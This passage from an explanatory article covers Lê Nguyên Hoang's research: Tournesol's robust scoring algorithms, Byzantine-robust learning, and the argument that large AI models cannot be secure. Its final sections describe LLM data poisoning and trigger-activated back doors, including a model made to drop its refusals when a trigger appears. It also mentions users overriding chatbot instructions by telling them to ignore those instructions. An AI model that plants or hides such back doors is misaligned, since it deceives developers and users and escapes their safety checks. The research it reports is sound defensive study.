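The function *f* describes the reports to expect when two videos are equally good, and the exponential shifts them towards the better video. Tournesol uses a flat *f*. The average report is about 3 out of 10 for videos one point apart, 7 for videos three points apart and 9 for videos ten points apart, and it stays within the slider's range however large the gap. But a flat *f* also implies that two equally good videos are as likely to get a 10 as a 0, which seems unlikely for real people. Fageot and colleagues describe alternatives that favour the middle of the slider, but leave open how much the choice changes the scores.

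Solidago then looks for the scores that best explain one user's reports, by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_a \theta_a^2 + \sum_{(a,b)} \Big[\Phi(\theta_a - \theta_b) - r_{ab}(\theta_a - \theta_b)\Big], \qquad \Phi(t) = \log\frac{\sinh t}{t}$$

The first sum pulls every score towards zero, less strongly when *σ* is large, so that a single comparison that strongly favours a video does not put it at the top. The second sum makes the scores fit the reports. There is always exactly one best set of scores, and a computer can find it quickly.

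Fageot and colleagues also prove that making an existing comparison more favourable to a video never lowers its score. If a contributor changes a report from 3 to 5 in favour of a video, and nothing else changes, the video's score rises. The guarantee doesn't cover new comparisons. If a video is already three points ahead of another, the model predicts a report of about 7 in its favour, so a new report of only 4 in its favour lowers its score. This is reasonable, because the new report is evidence that the gap is smaller than the model had estimated.

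Another theorem shows that a misclick can do only limited damage, since adding or changing one comparison moves a user's whole list of scores by a distance of at most about 5.7*σ*². This limit exists only because the slider has ends and the scores are pulled towards zero, and it gives little protection when *σ* is large.

In simulations with 500 items, the estimates got much worse as the share of compared pairs fell. Fageot and colleagues also tested sliders with different numbers of positions and found that more positions gave smaller errors. They describe Tournesol's 21 positions as a compromise between precision and keeping the choice simple. The slider test used comparisons of a fifth of all pairs, or about 100 per item, which is far more than most volunteers would make.

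### Different people, different scales

Different users' scores are hard to compare directly. In the 2021 data, the contributor "aidjango" kept the slider near the middle, while "le_science4all", an account that shares its name with Hoang's channel, used the extremes, although they had rated similar videos. Scores also depend on which videos a user compares. In the model of Fageot and colleagues, each user's scores average zero, so a typical video gets a zero whether the user compared only excellent videos or only bad ones.

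Hoang worked on this problem with Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022). Their algorithm, Mehestan, is named after one of Asia's earliest proto-parliaments. It aligns users' scores using the videos they have in common. In a small example from the paper, four videos have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter scores the first three at −3, −2 and 0, and another scores the last three at 0, 4 and 6. The two videos they share got −2 and 0 from the first voter and 0 and 4 from the second, whose gap is twice as large. Doubling the first voter's scores and adding 4 turns them into −2, 0 and 4, so the voters now agree on both shared videos. Together they give the four videos −2, 0, 4 and 6, which are the true scores doubled and increased by 2.

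With many voters, Mehestan first rescales each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of voters, it then compares the score gaps between videos that both have scored, which gives each voter one suggested scaling factor from every comparable voter. It averages these suggestions after trimming extreme ones, and does the same to find how far to shift each voter's scores up or down. If it didn't trim them, an attacker could distort honest people's scales without even rating the video under attack.

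For the final score of each video, Allouah and colleagues replace the ordinary median. Many videos have only one or two raters, and a lone rater controls the median completely. Their rule picks the number *z* that minimizes

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where the $\theta_n$ are the voters' aligned scores. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and each voter can pull against it with only a fixed strength. With *L* = 0.1, a lone voter moves a video from 0 to 0.1 at most, whether they give it a 5 or a 5,000. Twenty voters who all give it a 2 are just enough to bring it to 2. In the complete algorithm, which gives each separate stage a smaller *L* so that the total stays within bounds, removing any one voter changes any final score by at most *L*.

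The rule that stops an attacker from promoting an obscure video also holds back the mute news that Hoang wants recommenders to promote, because even a good video's score stays near zero until enough people have rated it.

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a unanimous opinion if every video has enough raters and every two voters have scored at least two videos in common, with each voter giving those videos different scores. For the four videos above, with *L* = 0.1, the proof guarantees this only with more than 1,280 raters per video. That many are sufficient but not necessary, and Allouah and colleagues got good results in simulations with only 150 voters and 300 items. Setting *L* to 0.1 instead of removing the limit reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped considerably when some voters were malicious. When each voter had scored very few items,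 however, Mehestan did worse than a simple median of scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because too few voters had items in common. The simulated attackers were also rather unsophisticated. They all submitted the same random scores, whereas a real attacker would choose which videos to promote.

### A small platform beside a very large one

Beylerian and colleagues also evaluated the whole pipeline on artificial data. They simulated 30 users, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and measured how closely Solidago's scores correlated with the preferences they had assigned to those users. This test can show whether the six steps work together, but not whether real contributors behave like the simulated ones or whether better recommendations leave viewers better informed.

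By the paper's 2024 revision, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made about 190,000 comparisons among 35,000 videos. That is an average of fewer than 19 comparisons per user and about 11 appearances per video. The public dataset is large for a volunteer project, but sparse enough that Mehestan's weakness with little data matters in practice. There was little activity outside French. In 2024, *Tournesol (English)*, a user-run discussion group, reported a week in which contributors compared only 17 new English-language videos. One of the videos it listed as most recommended had a score based on 24 comparisons by 12 people. With so few raters, a handful of well-placed accounts could change a ranking.

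Tournesol does not control YouTube's feed. Its main way around this is a browser extension, still under development in May 2026, that adds Tournesol's recommendations to the YouTube home page. The extension had 1,753 Firefox users according to a copy of its listing from August 2025, and more than 4,000 Chrome users in February 2026 according to the tracking site Chromeboard. Both figures are tiny beside YouTube's audience. People who install the extension have chosen to see these recommendations, so they are probably not the viewers Hoang worries about most.

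Community Notes, which lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts on X, has the advantage of running on the platform itself. It publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful, whereas Tournesol's first defence is to check that users are real people. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that a published note cut a post's later reposts by about 46% but its total reposts by only about 12%, because much of the spread came before the note. Tournesol has a similar problem with new videos, whose scores stay low until enough people have compared them.

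## Hostile data and the case against large AI models, 2020 to 2026

Somebody with enough fake accounts can try to change a video's score on Tournesol, and could also try to change billions of parameters in a neural network. Hoang studied this threat with El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and other computer scientists, most of them at EPFL.

Engineers often split the training of a model across many machines. Each worker examines part of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. A central server averages the gradients, updates the model and sends it back to the workers. A single malicious worker can ruin the result, because one sufficiently extreme gradient can move the average anywhere.

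Earlier defences replaced the average with a more robust aggregate but still relied on a trusted server. In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) used several servers, which regularly take medians of one another's parameters to keep their copies of the model close together. Their algorithm can tolerate just under a third of the servers and just under a third of the workers being Byzantine, but it increases training time by about 32%.

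The limit of a third comes from unpredictable network delays. Suppose that three of ten workers are malicious. The server can wait for only seven gradients, since the malicious workers may never send theirs. If the three missing workers are honest but slow, three of the seven gradients may be malicious, but the other four outnumber them. With four malicious workers, the server could wait for only six gradients, and four of those might be malicious.

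The algorithm also assumes that all workers have similar data and that nobody can create fake identities, neither of which is true of social media. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) dropped the first assumption and proved that attackers can then do more damage. When honest participants disagree, a malicious report can pass for an honest one. Let *K* be the largest gap between the gradients of any two honest participants, *f* the number of malicious participants and *h* the number of honest ones. On a network with unpredictable delays, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2*f*/*h* times *K*, where the error is the size of the gradient that remains after training (zero for a perfect solution). With 10 malicious participants among 100, that is about 22% of *K*.

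### False data and false votes

Data poisoning can be as dangerous as hacking a machine that helps train a model, even though somebody who posts fake comments controls no such machine and cannot choose gradients directly. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* for systems in which every user has a personal model that influences a shared one. If an attacker could steer the shared model to some target by sending false gradients, then some false dataset steers it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the attacker builds this dataset by making up random questions and labeling them with the answers that a model of their choice would give.

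The theorem requires a system that learns any user's preferences accurately from enough data and has convex loss functions, which are shaped like a single bowl, with no smaller dips where training could get stuck. Simple methods such as linear regression qualify. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not cover language models.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also found a simple defence. In a common design, each user's personal model pulls the shared model more strongly the further apart the two are, so a fake user with an extreme enough model can pull as strongly as they like. Replacing the squared distance in the training formula with the plain distance limits each user's pull. In experiments, this stopped attackers from moving the shared model wherever they wanted. Tournesol similarly limits the influence of a lone rater.

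The geometric median, a standard tool for secure learning, is the point with the smallest total distance to all participants' reports. Each participant has the same pull on it, and no minority can move it wherever they like. For a single number it is the ordinary median, which is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) examines votes on several numbers at once. In an example with three voters, one who lies can bring the result up to about 13% closer to what they want, and other arrangements of votes allow gains beyond any fixed limit. But when very many voters' reports come independently from the same smooth distribution, the possible gain has a limit, which the paper shows how to compute.

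Large gains also require the liar's preferences to fall in very precise places, so most people would gain little by lying. A vicious cycle is more worrying. A strategic voter does best by moving their report towards the questions on which other voters are already most divided. If everybody does this, the reports become even more polarized, and the other questions may end up having no effect on the result.

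### The argument that large models cannot be safe

Hoang and seven co-authors used this research to argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) that no large AI model can be both highly accurate and secure. Their claim covers recommenders and image generators as well as language models, and they do not expect engineers to fix the problem without a significant loss of accuracy. They revised the paper in May 2023, when ChatGPT was already in wide use.

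Their argument starts with the data. They estimate that all the world's books contain about 10<sup>13</sup> words, many of them untrustworthy, whereas a billion people each writing 300 words a day produce about 10<sup>15</sup> words in a decade. Companies that want more data therefore turn to what users write. Half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, came from social media conversations, and only 4% from Wikipedia. The most accurate models also tend to memorize their data, which takes a huge number of parameters. Users differ so much that they would finish the sentence "vaccines are" in incompatible ways, and their style alone often reveals who wrote a message.

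The argument depends on these differences. If all honest users drew plenty of data from the same distribution, an honest majority would be enough to make training resist poisoning. When honest users disagree, even estimating their average becomes a problem. Suppose ten people report numbers between −9 and 9, and one of them is malicious. Nine report −9 and one reports 9. If the 9 is false, the honest average is −9. If one of the −9s is false, the honest average is −7. The reports are the same in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least 1 in at least one of them.

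The general theorem is that no algorithm can guarantee

$$\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}_H\|^2 \le \frac{f^2}{2(N-f)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

Here *N* is the number of users, of whom *f* are malicious. Each user submits a vector, a list of numbers such as a gradient, and Δ is the maximum length allowed for a vector. $\hat{x}$ is the algorithm's estimate, and $\bar{x}_H$ is the true average of the honest users' vectors.

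El Mhamdi and colleagues apply this to a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and one malicious user in a thousand. They assume that Δ grows like the square root of the number of parameters, which makes it about a million. The squared error is then at least about a million, so the error is at least about 1,000, or 0.1% of Δ. Spread evenly, this error would change each parameter's entry by about 0.001, while a typical entry in the longest vectors is about 1. But an attacker would probably concentrate the error where it does the most harm. Honest vectors that point in different directions also partly cancel out, so their average may be far shorter than Δ. The size of the error therefore does not show how badly the model would behave.

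### Privacy has a price too

The paper makes a parallel argument about privacy. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data may not make any set of training outcomes more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance *δ*. For any method of averaging that meets this standard, there are inputs for which the expected squared error is at least

$$c\;\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon,\delta)\,d\,\Delta^2}{N^2(\log 2d)^4}$$

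where *d* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant, and *σ* is a positive function that never gets smaller as the privacy standard gets stricter. *N* and Δ have the same meaning as before.

If Δ² grows like *d*, the bound is roughly *d*²/*N*². El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters, which is impossible with trillions of parameters. But this approximation leaves out the bound's logarithmic factor. For a trillion parameters and a billion users, *d*²/*N*² is a million, and the logarithmic factor divides it by about 640,000. Unless *σ* is very large, the full bound implies only a tiny minimum error at that scale. Real private training may have a much larger error, but the theorem does not prove that it must.

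The paper's practical objections to privacy claims are more convincing. Some developers protect each piece of text separately rather than each person. If *ε* is 3 for one message and somebody repeats a secret in five messages, the simplest guarantee weakens to a factor of $e^{15}$, or more than three million. Even a strict guarantee for each person fails when the secret is in other people's data, as when parents discuss their child's health by email. An encrypted messaging app protects a message once it is sent, but a smart keyboard has access to every word as the user types and may use it to train a model.

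### From an average to a whole model

Both theorems concern averages. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the results extend to language models, because training consists largely of repeatedly averaging gradients. They add that some simple learning problems amount to computing an average, so an algorithm that could solve *every* learning problem securely would also have to average securely. They also rely on the *Jungle* paper, which proved that collaborative learning in general is as hard as a form of robust averaging.

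That rules out a method that is secure in all cases, but it does not show that any particular language model is a hard case. The poisoning theorem concerns the worst possible reports, and nobody has derived from it how often a real chatbot would give false or dangerous answers. The paper describes secure training as "unlikely" to be easier than secure averaging, which is a much weaker claim than the "impossible" in its title.

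They are also right that the safety measures of 2023 offered no guarantee. Testers could check only a tiny share of possible prompts, and about 15% of each day's Google searches were new to Google. Users could defeat a chatbot's hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them. Further training on cleaner data reduced harmful output but could not rule it out. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, though most complex software lacks one too.

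The paper also calls language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, because the models repeat and amplify their training data. This description is now out of date, since AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which they could not have done by repeating old text. The security argument does not depend on the phrase, however, because even a model that can discover a new proof has learned from documents written by strangers, some of whom may have wanted to change its behaviour.

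### Bot farms, certificates and a moratorium

Hoang and his co-authors considered even their own theorem too optimistic, because it treats everyone except the attackers as a good source. Real people also write hate speech and misinformation, and disinformation campaigns encourage them to spread more. Facebook alone removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Generative AI makes such accounts cheaper to run and their posts easier to produce, so Hoang and his co-authors warned that malicious users might become a majority, at which point medians no longer help.

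They therefore wanted researchers to develop reliable ways of certifying who provides data, ideally through a "proof of personhood", a unique digital identifier for every human being. They also asked for large public datasets of human judgments like Tournesol's. Certificates would make bot farms far less useful, but they would not stop real people from lying about their preferences, as the work on the geometric median shows. Certificates also would not protect the public from the developer. They cited a 2022 proof that whoever trains a model can plant a back door that no practical test would find, and argued that secure models need decentralized training that outsiders can verify.

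El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed that regulators presume large models violate privacy and discrimination law until their developers show otherwise to an independent, well-funded agency, much as drug and aircraft makers have to prove that their products are safe. They also called for a moratorium on companies and public bodies selling large AI models or deploying them widely, but none followed. They said that people should at least frown on rushed use.

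The paper does not resolve a difficulty with the proposal for certification. If accurate large models cannot be secure, none could pass a test that required security, and certification would amount to a ban. If regulators accept some insecurity, they have to decide how much. The theorems give them little help because they do not show how much harm a given level of insecurity would do to people, whereas aviation regulators can at least count crashes.

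Hoang, El Mhamdi and another co-author, Sébastien Rouault, listed an affiliation with the security company Calicarpa on the 2023 revision. In 2024 Hoang took his concerns to general readers in *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms"), a 368-page book written with Jean-Lou Fourquet (Hoang and Fourquet, 2024). The publisher's description calls recommenders the civilizational issue of the century and claims that algorithms dangerous to humanity have controlled our attention for a decade while we look the other way. "Control" is a strong word, since most large experiments on feeds found small or undetectable effects on opinions. Hoang and 20 others also contributed to a French volume on AI published in December 2025, according to EUR ArTeC (2025), a French graduate school for the arts and technology.

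### 250 poisoned documents

The best experimental test of the poisoning argument is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted to create a back door that would make a model produce nonsense after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

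A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model tested. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

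Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing and did about as well as before on standard tests, so an ordinary safety check would probably have missed the back door.

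This supports Hoang's fear of poisoning, but for a different reason than his theorem gives. In the theorem, the unavoidable error shrinks as malicious users become a smaller share of the total, as long as Δ stays the same. At 0.00016% it would be almost zero. But the theorem describes the best possible defence, while the experiment tested ordinary training with no special defence. A back door also affects only prompts that contain the trigger, so it can succeed while the model's average error hardly changes. Bounds on average error therefore miss some of the easiest attacks, and large models can be easier to poison than those bounds suggest.

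When the researchers trained a poisoned model of 6.9 billion parameters further on clean data, a back door that switched its language from English to German gradually weakened, though how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether back doors planted early in training survive realistic safety training, and earlier studies of that question were inconclusive. Anthropic says nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which had earlier proved harder to induce than gibberish.

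Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Attackers also have to get their pages into the training data. These advantages help only if developers look, and 250 documents are very hard to find among billions.
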